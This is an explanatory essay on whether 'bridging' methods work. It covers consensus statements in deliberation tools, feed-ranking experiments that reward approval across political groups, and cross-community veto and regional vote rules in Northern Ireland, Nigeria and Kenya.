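Vague statements have an advantage in any process that rewards broad approval, because each side can interpret them in its own way. Uber's supporters and opponents could both ask for a fair regulatory regime while disagreeing about what was fair. The organizers of the peacebuilders' dialogue expect bridging methods to favor "anodyne" statements for this reason, and worry that the results may be too general to base a peace agreement on.

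Their own results only partly support this. The least popular of the ten statements, the call to end the occupation and settlement expansion, was one of the most specific, yet participants gave it the second-highest priority among the five messages. The more general statement on self-determination had the most approval but ranked fourth. If the organizers had kept only the statement with the highest minimum, they would have dropped one that mattered more to participants. But the message that participants ranked first, about condemning violence and promoting human dignity, was also very general.

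Specific statements can also win broad support. The comment about letting drivers join several fleets gave Taiwan's government a clear rule to adopt, and the call for a ceasefire and the release of all hostages is explicit about what should happen. The study of ambiguity in Polis comments, discussed earlier, found no tendency for ambiguous statements to get higher bridging scores. These methods therefore risk producing vague agreement, but they don't inevitably do so.

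Sometimes people agree on a goal but not on the difficult question of how to achieve it. Tang reports that participants in the Uber consultation agreed that the government should encourage or fund cooperative ride platforms in areas with poor service, but could not agree on whether it should pay for research and development or work with cities to offer tax incentives. Such partial agreement is still useful, as long as the summary also includes what remains unsettled.

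A statement can also be specific but avoid the main dispute. More than 10,000 people voted in a discussion on Join about whether to use caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. Some supported caning, some opposed it, and a third group thought it was too mild. The comments that won agreement were about prevention, and led to proposals such as alcohol locks and confiscating drunk drivers' cars. MIT Technology Review took this as a sign that people had realized they were asking the wrong question. But, as in the earlier example of rent caps, the groups may have agreed on prevention while still disagreeing about punishment.

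Language models can hide a disagreement by rewording it. Bakker and colleagues give a randomly chosen example in which three people discuss whether to lower speed limits. One wants lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another wants to lower some limits in built-up areas, and the third thinks the limits are mostly fine. The model's statement is that current limits are appropriate, but that the authorities should enforce them better and teach people how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It includes the first person's concern about pollution but replaces the demand for lower limits with an education campaign.

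Whether this counts as common ground depends on the definition. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses the term for claims that participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't personally believe them. This standard is reasonable for setting a meeting's agenda but too weak for deciding a policy, because people may accept a statement as a fair summary and still oppose government action based on it. The paper also suggests that statements could list both what the group agrees on and where it disagrees, which would make readers less likely to mistake acceptance of a summary for support for a policy.

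A second vote could test whether people who approve a statement also agree on a specific decision. After people approve the statement about speed limits, for example, the organizers could ask whether they would accept keeping the limit on a particular road at 30 miles per hour. If support remains high on both sides, the agreement is specific enough to act on, but if it falls sharply on one side, people agreed only on the wording. The organizers could also repeat the questions a few months later to test whether the agreement lasts, and put them to people who took no part in the discussion to test whether others share it.

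## What happens when feeds reward cross-group approval instead of engagement?

In field experiments, some feeds that demote hostile posts or add reliable news have slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties. The one feed that selected posts for their predicted appeal to both parties had no significant effect on hostility, and its users spent less time on X.

### A feed as a group decision

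A feed divides people's limited attention among far more posts than anyone can read. Ovadya and Thorburn describe this as filling slots. Each slot on the screen holds one post, so giving it to one author denies it to others. Everyone sees a different feed, but the choice of posts is still partly collective, because platforms use the reactions of similar people to predict what each person will react to.

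Engagement ranking estimates how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results. Twitter's algorithm used ten types of reaction in April 2023, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Suppose a like counts as 1 and a reply as 5. A post with a 40 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply scores 0.5. A post with a 10 percent chance of each scores 0.6 and ranks higher. Giving all users their highest-scoring posts maximizes the total of weighted reactions, much as a utilitarian rule maximizes total benefit.

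But reactions don't reliably measure benefit. A furious reply adds as much to an engagement score as a grateful one. If a post upsets someone who then scrolls past it, the score doesn't change, whereas a utilitarian rule would subtract the harm. People who react to everything also have more influence than people who read quietly, even if they benefit no more.

CBS News reports that Facebook's internal research found that people who engage with a post don't necessarily want to see more like it. According to an internal document from 2019, users had said what they wanted more of, but the company ignored them for "business reasons".

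### What readers say they want

Milli and colleagues tested how well engagement ranking matches what people say they want. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users rated the ten tweets at the top of their engagement feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The engagement feed had more tweets that attacked the users' political opponents, and its tweets made users feel worse about those opponents.

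Readers valued the engagement feed's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (the typical spread of the answers), but valued its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people wanted to read about politics, though not to what they wanted to read in general.

The researchers then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and partisan hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed can therefore give readers more of what they want without bridging groups, because a Democrat may sincerely want to read attacks on Republicans.

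Readers could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side. A real platform has far more than twenty tweets to choose from, so it might also find more civil posts from the other side that people want to read.

### Scoring reactions or scoring text

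A feed can add bridging by giving more weight to reactions from people who usually disagree. Documents leaked by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen suggest that the company tested this on comments. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, comments that diverse audiences liked were "much less likely" to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence. This is evidence about the comments' quality, but it doesn't show that the ranking changed how readers felt about each other. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) write in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that Meta, Facebook's owner, "previously" used this signal, which suggests that it has stopped.

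The other way is to score the text itself, as Google's Perspective software does. Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, trained its classifiers for qualities such as compassion on 11,973 comments rated by people. A classifier can score a post before anyone has reacted to it and without data on anyone's politics.

However, it measures how people write rather than who agrees with them. A courteous argument for banning abortion could score well even if half the readers reject it, while a blunt correction that both sides accept could score badly. The classifiers also make mistakes. Stray and colleagues stopped using the nuance classifier because it mostly responded to comment length.

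Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and attributes the closure to lower demand for a separate tool now that AI has improved. Platforms can get similar scores from a general-purpose language model. They can also ask the model to predict how each political side would react, which combines the two approaches.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

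Stray and colleagues tested both text scores and predicted reactions in the largest of these experiments. They recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension changed what they saw from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election.

The researchers chose the first two rankers below, and a panel of experts picked the other three in a competition:

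- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if they scored well on Jigsaw's positive qualities.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both parties to value.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
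- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings.

Diverse Approval comes closest to the bridging rules in earlier sections. The model estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and its bridging score was the lower of the two ratings, as under the minimum rule.

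The table shows each ranker's effect compared with normal feeds. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranker | Polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Facebook, minutes per day | X, minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
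| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

The polarization measure combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. All five rankers together reduced it by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small change. On a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, people rated their own side about 40 points warmer than the other side on average. The rankers narrowed this gap by 1.5 points, a result just short of the usual standard of significance. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so the change would undo around two and a half years of growth.

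This change reflected both slightly warmer feelings towards opponents and about as much cooling towards people's own party. Neither shift was significant by itself. Someone who wants less hostility between the parties may welcome both, but cooling towards one's own party is not the mutual trust that Ovadya and Thorburn want bridging to produce. General trust in other people did rise, by 1.7 points out of 100.

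The rankers had no significant overall effect on most other outcomes, including wellbeing, empathy with the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news. Even Add News did not improve news knowledge. People's reported experience of the platforms got slightly worse, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many, one or two may look significant by chance. A simple correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005. The worse user experience meets that threshold, but the reduction in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, does not. All five estimates for polarization are in the same direction, which is still encouraging, although they are not independent evidence because the five groups share one control group.

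### Why did Diverse Approval do so little?

The experiment can't rule out that Diverse Approval affects polarization. The margin of error for its effect runs from a reduction of about 0.05 standard deviations to an increase of about 0.02, so it could be as effective as the best rankers. It also started a month later than the two Jigsaw rankers and ran for only about three months before the final survey. But Add News started at the same time as Diverse Approval and had a significant effect.

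The implementation may be partly to blame. Nobody systematically checked whether the language model's ratings matched what Republicans and Democrats value. The replacement posts came from the same pool of news outlets, civil society groups and politicians for everyone, whatever their interests. A ranker that used real reactions from both sides might do better, but none of the five rankers used them.

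The time people spent on X fell by about a sixth of the average, which could also be because they lost posts from familiar accounts. But time on X rose with Challenging Stereotypes, which also replaced political posts.

Stray and colleagues' headline result on time is that the five rankers together increased use of X by 0.32 minutes a day, but this figure probably leaves out three of the rankers, including the one that reduced use. They report the same figure for the two Jigsaw rankers alone, and a simple average of all five results is about 0.13.

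### Other trials

A shorter experiment gives clearer evidence that showing people fewer hostile posts can help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 X users for ten days in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. After three days of normal use, the researchers moved flagged posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'.

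People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Chance is less likely to explain both results than either one alone. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the feed with fewer hostile posts, but a survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly either.

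Stray and colleagues compare this 2.1-degree effect with their own 1.5, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.5 is the change in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. Part of that change came from people cooling towards their own side, so the warming towards opponents alone must have been less than 1.5 degrees. The ten-day study was also more intensive. It removed about 91 percent of the hostile posts people would otherwise have seen on X, and its researchers asked participants to use X only on the web. Participants in the longer study could still see their normal feeds on their phones.

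During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta ran several large experiments that tried chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes measurably affected polarization. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary of the later Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that the Meta changes failed because they showed people more posts from the other side in general, rather than more of its bridging posts. This is plausible, but Diverse Approval was meant to show people more bridging posts from the other side, and it had no significant effect either.

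In a trial on Bluesky, feeds changed what people saw and what they believed about others, but not how they behaved. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the study, which William Brady led and Nature published. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used an engagement feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that gave less weight to toxic posts and the most prolific users, and more weight to constructive posts.

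Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Its users also thought people in their network were more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. The redesigned feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results might differ on a platform with a more even political split.

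All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, so people who write posts had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changes its ranking, because politicians and journalists would adapt and less polarized users would share less polarizing posts. People might also learn to phrase the same attacks politely, particularly if the platform scores the text of posts. Only a trial on a whole platform, or on entire communities within one, could show which response is more common.

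### Who chooses the groups?

Diverse Approval counts only two groups, Republicans and Democrats. It leaves out independents and divisions within each party, and other countries would need different groups. A post about policing could appeal to the average voter in both parties and still anger most people in the neighborhoods it describes.

Ovadya and Thorburn propose inferring relationships from data such as likes, replies and shares instead of setting groups in advance. But, as with Community Notes, the most active users then have the most influence on which divisions the software finds.

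Text classifiers can rank posts without sorting readers into groups, but they depend on the judgment of the people who rate the training comments. Those raters may have different ideas of compassion or good reasoning from some of the people whose posts are ranked.

### Would platforms accept lower use?

Platforms earn money from attention, so they have a reason to reject a feed that people use less. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that optimizing more for bridging means optimizing less for engagement, but consider it an open question how much the two conflict. They compare bridging to a subsidy that offsets a harm to others. If a divisive post makes politics worse for everyone, including people who never use the platform, the company doesn't bear that harm and won't account for it unless someone makes it do so.

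The experiments suggest that the conflict is often small. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranker reduced polarization and had no significant effect on total time across the three platforms. But use of Facebook fell, so its owner might object even if X would not. Diverse Approval was the only ranker that significantly reduced total time, so a platform that tried it would lose user time for a benefit that researchers have not yet detected.

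Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create bridging feeds. The project doesn't need a large company's consent, but the people who choose a bridging feed may already be the least hostile.

### Is it neutral to favor agreement?

A feed that favors agreement can show people less political content. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million links shared on Facebook in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*. A simple version of bridging raised the quality of the top-ranked websites, but it could also lower the ranking of links about controversial topics.

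Suppose 80 percent of each party approve of a recipe post. One post about abortion has 45 percent approval in one party and 40 percent in the other, and a second has 85 percent and 5 percent. The minimum rule scores the three posts 0.80, 0.40 and 0.05. If a feed has plenty of recipes, neither abortion post will appear near the top, even though the first is unusually acceptable to both sides for a post on that subject.

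One solution is to compare posts only with others on similar topics. Diverse Approval did something like this by replacing political posts with other political posts and keeping them to at least 15 percent of the feed. The first abortion post would then compete with the second instead of with the recipe. Somebody still has to decide how much politics a feed should contain. The second post would also still rank below the first, even though it may express what one party actually thinks.

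Scoring the text treats opposing positions more neutrally, because a respectful argument for either side can rank highly, but it is less neutral about tone. People angry about a real injustice may have good reason to express moral outrage, and a ranker that demotes outrage makes their complaint harder to find.

Defenders of bridging reply that existing feeds aren't neutral either. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. Users who tried the algorithm began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching it off. Chronological feeds favor whoever posts most often. Every ranking therefore needs a justification, but the bias of existing feeds doesn't by itself justify favoring agreement.

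Ovadya and Thorburn justify bridging by their goal of productive conflict, which doesn't require "making everyone believe the same things". The outcomes Stray and colleagues measured fit this goal, since people can dislike their opponents less without changing their minds about policy. To check that a feed only reduces this dislike, researchers would also need to test whether it changes people's views on the issues.

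Users can't easily check for themselves. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent of participants, including those whose feeds had not changed, said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. A platform that adopts bridging should therefore tell users and let them turn it off. Ovadya doubts that letting people choose their own ranking is enough, with good reason. If few people choose a bridging feed, politicians and journalists will keep writing for the feeds everyone else uses.

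## What has happened where constitutions require support from several groups?

In Northern Ireland, a cross-community vote lets either unionists or nationalists block measures that most of the legislature supports, and parties have often used it in disputes that had little to do with either community. In Nigeria and Kenya, a presidential candidate needs a minimum share of the vote in many regions. The requirement has led to two major court cases in Nigeria, but it has not yet kept the leading candidate from office in either country.

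Rules requiring support from several groups are much older than Polis or Community Notes. Since 1848, Switzerland has required a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to approve changes to its constitution. The *Northern Ireland Constitution Act 1973* let a British minister hand over power only to an executive "likely to be widely accepted throughout the community". Both rules set thresholds, and the law specifies in advance which groups count.

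### Northern Ireland's two tests

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended three decades of violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Members of the Assembly it created designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. Most decisions need only a simple majority. Where the law requires cross-community support, a measure must pass one of two tests:

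- **Parallel consent:** a majority of the members voting, including a majority of the nationalists and a majority of the unionists.
- **Weighted majority:** 60 percent of the members voting, including 40 percent of the nationalists and 40 percent of the unionists.

The first row of the table shows a real vote from January 2026 on a motion for Northern Ireland to have observers in the European Parliament. The figures come from the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026). The other rows show hypothetical votes by the same 83 members.

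| Nationalists in favor (of 34) | Unionists in favor (of 33) | Others in favor (of 16) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0 | 16 | 50 (60.2%) | Fails both tests |
| 34 | 13 | 16 | 63 (75.9%) | Fails both tests |
| 34 | 14 | 16 | 64 (77.1%) | Passes by weighted majority |
| 18 | 17 | 7 | 42 (50.6%) | Passes by parallel consent |

One measure can therefore fail with 63 votes while another passes with 42. A measure that one community mostly dislikes can pass more easily under the weighted majority test, because the votes of 14 of the 33 unionists are enough if support elsewhere is high.

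Bills fail in the same way. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that a bill on Irish-language schools fell in November 2026, although 43 of the 73 members present voted for it. The unionist parties opposed the bill, and its 59 percent support narrowly missed even the overall share that a weighted majority requires.

### The petition of concern

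Both of those votes needed cross-community support only because members asked for it. Any 30 members can demand it by signing a petition of concern. Thirty members were 28 percent of the Assembly when it had 108 members, and are a third now that it has 90.

The Committee on the Administration of Justice, a Belfast human rights group, argues in *Implementing the ‘Petition of Concern’* (2018) that the Assembly never used these petitions as the 1998 agreement intended. A petition was supposed to send the measure to a special committee, which would check it against equality and human rights standards. According to evidence in Hansard (2021), the record of the British parliament, no petition had ever led to such a committee, and some petitions had blocked equality measures.

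Parties used the petition sparingly at first. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Additional info on petitions of concern* (2013) records 40 petitions before the 2011 election, of which 22 came from unionists, 16 from nationalists and 2 from both. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* covers the five years to 2016 and matches signatures to parties. Members of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) signed 86 of the 115 petitions. With 38 seats, the party could reach the required 30 signatures alone. Members of Sinn Féin and members of the SDLP, the two nationalist parties, each signed 29.

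There were fewer disputes than petitions, because parties filed a separate petition for each amendment they opposed. The 115 petitions concerned 31 bills and motions. The DUP petitioned against 47 amendments to a single welfare bill, and Sinn Féin and the SDLP then used petitions to stop the bill itself.

Petitions in the Northern Ireland Assembly have been used against welfare cuts, which are not an obvious case of one community dominating the other, because both include people who depend on welfare. In November 2015, members voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked it. Petitions also saved three members, one from Sinn Féin and two from the DUP, from punishment for misconduct.

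The veto did not stop lawmaking. Alex Schwartz, a legal scholar, pointed out that the Assembly passed 86 laws after its return in 2007, while the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto, passed only 15 more in the same period. But these counts don't measure how many proposals parties dropped because they expected a petition.

### Reform and return

The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* made petitions harder to use. The 30 signatories must now include members of at least two parties, or independents. After a 14-day wait, 30 members must confirm the petition. Members can no longer use a petition against a sanction for misconduct or against the first vote on a bill's general principles.

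Election results may have mattered more than the Act. Since 2017, no party has held 30 seats, so none could have lodged a petition alone anyway. The DUP tried to stop a bill on integrated schools, which teach Catholics and Protestants together, but the Ulster Unionists refused to sign its petition. The bill passed, according to Q Radio's *Stormont assembly passes integrated education bill*.

The motion on European observers was the first that a petition had blocked since the vote on same-sex marriage, according to agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*. The signatories came from three parties, all unionist. Requiring signatures from two parties therefore doesn't ensure support from two communities, and parties competing for the same voters can easily satisfy the rule. A motion calling for an EU office in Belfast passed by 47 votes to 29 the same day, because nobody had petitioned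 against it.

The observer motion also had no legal force. The agreement behind the reform said that petitions shouldn't apply to such motions, but the Assembly had not written the necessary rules, as the SDLP's *O'Toole* (2026) complained. It may have done so since, because Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland's community veto problem been solved?* (2026), a report on a December seminar, lists non-binding motions among those excluded from petitions.

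Even after the reform, parties can petition against a bill for reasons that don't show harm to their community, as happened with the bill on Irish-language schools. The bill would have required the education department to plan how to staff these schools. Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports that the DUP's leader linked the petition to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in a dispute over parades at Drumcree. The Ulster Unionist leader objected that the bill duplicated existing work and cost too much. Neither reason shows how a staffing plan would harm unionists as a community.

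At the seminar, Schwartz proposed asking for such an explanation. A petition about flags, language or national identity would be presumed legitimate, but opponents could defeat it by showing that the measure did no appreciable harm to another community. Bosnia has a comparable test, in which a group that claims a threat to its "vital interest" must first go through conciliation and then persuade the Constitutional Court that the threat is real. Belgium's mechanism only delays a measure. These checks would reduce frivolous vetoes, but a court that decides what harms a community takes some of the power that the veto was meant to give the community's representatives.

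These vetoes are separate from the rule that has repeatedly brought down Northern Ireland's government. The First Minister and deputy First Minister come from different communities and can hold office only together, so either side can end the government by withdrawing. Sinn Féin did this in 2017 after a scandal over a heating subsidy, and the DUP did it in 2022 in protest at post-Brexit trade rules. In October 2026, two DUP politicians wanted their party to withdraw again, according to The Irish Times' *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont* (2026). In Hansard's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021), the SDLP's Colum Eastwood argued that frustration over vetoes contributed to earlier collapses. That is plausible, but he was also counting two vetoes inside the executive, which the reform of petitions did not change.

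### Do members designated "other" count for less?

The votes of members designated "other" count towards the overall majority but not towards either community's share. They can still decide the outcome. In the last row of the table, the 35 unionists and nationalists in favor needed the votes of seven "other" members to reach a majority.

Objections from members who are neither unionist nor nationalist carry less weight. Twenty of the 33 unionists can block a measure that the remaining 63 members all support. Members who are neither would have to make up half of the chamber to block a measure that all unionists and nationalists support.

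Suppose an assembly has three parties that each vote as a bloc: 35 unionists, 35 nationalists and 20 others. Under simple majority rule, any two parties can pass a measure. Each party therefore decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which is half the time if every combination of votes is equally likely. Under the cross-community rules, a measure passes if the unionists and the nationalists both support it and fails otherwise, so the third party's votes never affect the result.

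Schwartz has made this kind of calculation for the real Assembly. The Alliance Party, which designates as other and is now the third-largest party, loses about 41 percentage points of voting power when the Assembly switches from simple majority to cross-community rules. Some of that loss occurs because a stricter rule makes measures harder to pass, so most parties, including Sinn Féin, decide the result less often. Alliance's share of all the parties' power, a better measure of fairness, falls by about 24 points. Only the DUP gains. The calculation treats all combinations of votes as equally likely, although unionist parties often vote together, so the figures describe the rules better than they predict actual votes.

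Fixed groups can also lead people to misdescribe themselves. In November 2001, David Trimble failed to win election as First Minister under a rule meant to measure unionist consent, because slightly more unionists voted against him than for him. A few days later, three Alliance members who were not unionists redesignated as unionists, and he won.

The Green Party proposed abolishing designations and requiring a two-thirds majority, which would make everyone's vote count equally, according to The Detail's *Petition of concern*. The 33 unionists could still have blocked the observer motion, since 50 of 83 votes is less than two thirds. But a community with less than a third of the seats would lose its protection, which is one reason to keep designations. *Reform of a constitutional fundamental* defends the principle of consent from both communities and argues that current calls to weaken it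 don't reflect political reality. Recent polling partly supports that view. After the dispute at Drumcree resumed, Alliance fell to 9 percent, its first single-figure result in five years. A reform designed around the center's growth could look premature at the next election.

### Regional thresholds in Nigeria and Kenya

Nigeria and Kenya require presidential candidates, rather than laws, to win support from several regions. Nigeria adopted its rule after a civil war that began when the southeast tried to secede. The rule was meant to prevent any one region from choosing the president alone.

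| Rule | Overall requirement | Regional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 1979 | Most votes | 25% of the vote in each of at least two thirds of the 19 states |
| Nigeria, since 1999 | Most votes, if there are more than two candidates | 25% in each of at least two thirds of the 36 states "and the Federal Capital Territory" |
| Kenya, 1992 to 2010 | Most votes | 25% in each of at least five of the eight provinces |
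| Kenya, since 2010 | More than half of the votes | 25% in each of more than half of the 47 counties |

These thresholds are much milder than the minimum rule, which scores an option by the group that likes it least. A Nigerian candidate can meet the threshold with no votes in 12 of the 36 states. If all states had the same number of voters, 25 percent in the other 24 would be about 17 percent of the national vote.

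To win Nigeria's 1979 presidential election, a candidate needed the most votes nationwide and at least a quarter of the vote in two thirds of the 19 states, which is 12⅔ states. Shehu Shagari had the most votes, with 34 percent, and at least a quarter of the vote in 12 states. In Kano, his thirteenth-best state, he had 19.9 percent. His closest rival, Obafemi Awolowo, argued that a state can't be divided and that Shagari therefore needed 25 percent in 13. The electoral commission ruled that Shagari needed a quarter of the votes in only two thirds of Kano, which it took to be one sixth of the state's vote, or 16.7 percent. The Supreme Court upheld his victory. If it had ruled against him, an electoral college of legislators would have chosen the president.

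The 2023 dispute was about how to read the word "and" in the constitution. Bola Tinubu won with 37 percent of the vote and passed 25 percent in more than 24 states, but got less than 20 percent in the Federal Capital Territory, which contains Abuja. His opponents argued that the constitution made 25 percent there a separate condition, which would have given a veto to a place that cast about 2 percent of the national vote. The courts held instead that the territory counts like a state. That makes 37 units, and two thirds of 37 is again a fraction, but Tinubu had enough states that the rounding didn't matter.

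Kenya's requirement can block a candidate who has an outright majority. If all counties were the same size, a candidate with 90 percent in 23 of them and 20 percent in the other 24 would have 54 percent of the national vote but would fall one county short. Real counties differ greatly in their number of voters. In 2022, Nairobi had about 2.4 million registered voters and Lamu about 81,000, yet each counted as one county toward the requirement.

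In both Kenya and Nigeria, a candidate who fails to meet the regional requirement can still win in a later round. Kenya holds a run-off between the two leading candidates, and whoever gets more votes wins, regardless of region. Nigeria applies the regional requirement again in its second round but drops it if a third is needed. Somebody has to be president, so the rules can't preserve the status quo, as Northern Ireland's do when a bill fails. Dropping the requirement avoids the status quo bias of most thresholds, but it also means that a regional majority can eventually win if its voters stay united.

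### Do candidates seek wider support?

The 1979 results fit the idea that the rule favors candidates with broad support. Awolowo finished less than five points behind Shagari nationally, but his votes were concentrated in the southwest, and he won at least a quarter of the vote in only six states. Shagari, a northerner, won large majorities in southeastern states such as Rivers and Cross River, where smaller ethnic groups feared domination by larger neighbors.

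That pattern doesn't prove that the rule changed how he campaigned. No ethnic group in Nigeria is large enough to win alone, so a serious candidate needs allies elsewhere under almost any rule. The effect of Kenya's rule is hard to isolate for the same reason. The political scientist Jeremy Horowitz, in *The Ethnic Logic of Campaign Strategy in Diverse Societies* (2016), studied the 2007 campaign and found that the leading candidates concentrated on voters from groups without a candidate of their own in the race, rather than on their own strongholds. His explanation is that candidates could already count on their own group, so they had more to gain by pursuing other voters. They would have had that incentive without any regional threshold.

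The threshold has had little effect in recent Kenyan elections because it is easy to meet. In 2022, William Ruto reached 25 percent in 39 counties, and the loser, Raila Odinga, reached it in 34. The harder requirement for Ruto was winning more than half of the national vote, and he received 50.5 percent.

Thresholds can also help an incumbent. Kenya's government introduced one in 1992, shortly before the first multiparty election in decades, when its opponents had strong support only in certain regions. President Daniel arap Moi won with about 36 percent of the vote and was the only candidate to meet the threshold in five provinces.

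Broad support at the polls does not guarantee that the losers will accept the result. The declared winners of Kenya's 2007 election and Nigeria's 2011 election had both met the regional requirement, but violence afterwards killed more than a thousand people in Kenya and about 800 in Nigeria.

A quarter of the vote is also a crude target. A candidate gains nothing under the rule by raising support in a state from 5 percent to 20, or from 30 percent to 60. Candidates can also reach the target by making a deal with a local leader who delivers a bloc of votes, without changing any policy that voters there dislike.

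### Guaranteed vetoes or incentives?

Northern Ireland and Nigeria represent two sides of an old argument about how to govern divided societies. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), the political scientist Arend Lijphart held that each major group should have a guaranteed share of power. His system, which he called consociational democracy, combines governments that include all the main groups, proportional representation, self-government for each group in its own affairs, and mutual vetoes. Leaders can then compromise safely, because no group can lose anything vital in a vote.

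Donald Horowitz, in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), replied that such a system gives leaders little reason to compromise. If only unionists vote for unionist parties, a unionist leader's most dangerous rival is another unionist, who can call any concession a betrayal. Horowitz wanted electoral rules that make politicians depend on votes from other groups, and considered Nigeria's regional requirement a good example.

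Recent events in Northern Ireland look much as Horowitz would predict. In the week the DUP petitioned against the bill on Irish-language schools, a poll put the party on 14 percent, level with the more hardline Traditional Unionist Voice. Giving way to Sinn Féin would have been risky, while a veto did the party little harm. Schwartz similarly argues that parties could trade a loss on one issue for a gain on another, but that in a divided society they struggle to persuade their own voters to accept the deal.

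Lijphart's strongest reply is that a minority gets less from influencing an election than from holding a veto. Suppose 60 percent of voters belong to one group and 40 percent to another, and the larger group has two candidates, a moderate and a hardliner. The smaller group's votes may elect the moderate, which is better for that group than the hardliner winning, but it still has no president of its own and no power to stop a law. If the moderate later decides that the larger group's votes are enough, the incentive to appeal to the smaller group disappears, whereas a veto would still let that group block laws.

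These countries' records are not enough to settle the argument. Northern Ireland has avoided a return to large-scale violence since 1998, but ceasefires, police reform and the release of prisoners all contributed. Nigeria and Kenya differ from Northern Ireland in too many ways for a direct comparison, and each has many ethnic groups rather than two large ones. It is clear who should hold a veto when there are two main groups, but giving one to each of dozens of groups would make it hard to pass anything, so a threshold that a candidate can meet in several different ways is more practical.

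The two theorists are closer on who should define the groups. Lijphart later argued that it is usually better to let groups define themselves, for example through proportional elections, than to name them in a constitution. Northern Ireland does this only partly, since members choose their own designation but only two of the three choices come with a veto. Nigeria's constitution uses states instead of naming ethnic groups, and politicians can redraw the states. There were 19 in 1979 and there are 36 now, which changed the groups whose support a president needs. Nigeria also combines incentives with a guarantee, since the constitution requires the president to appoint at least one minister from every state, including those that voted for someone else.
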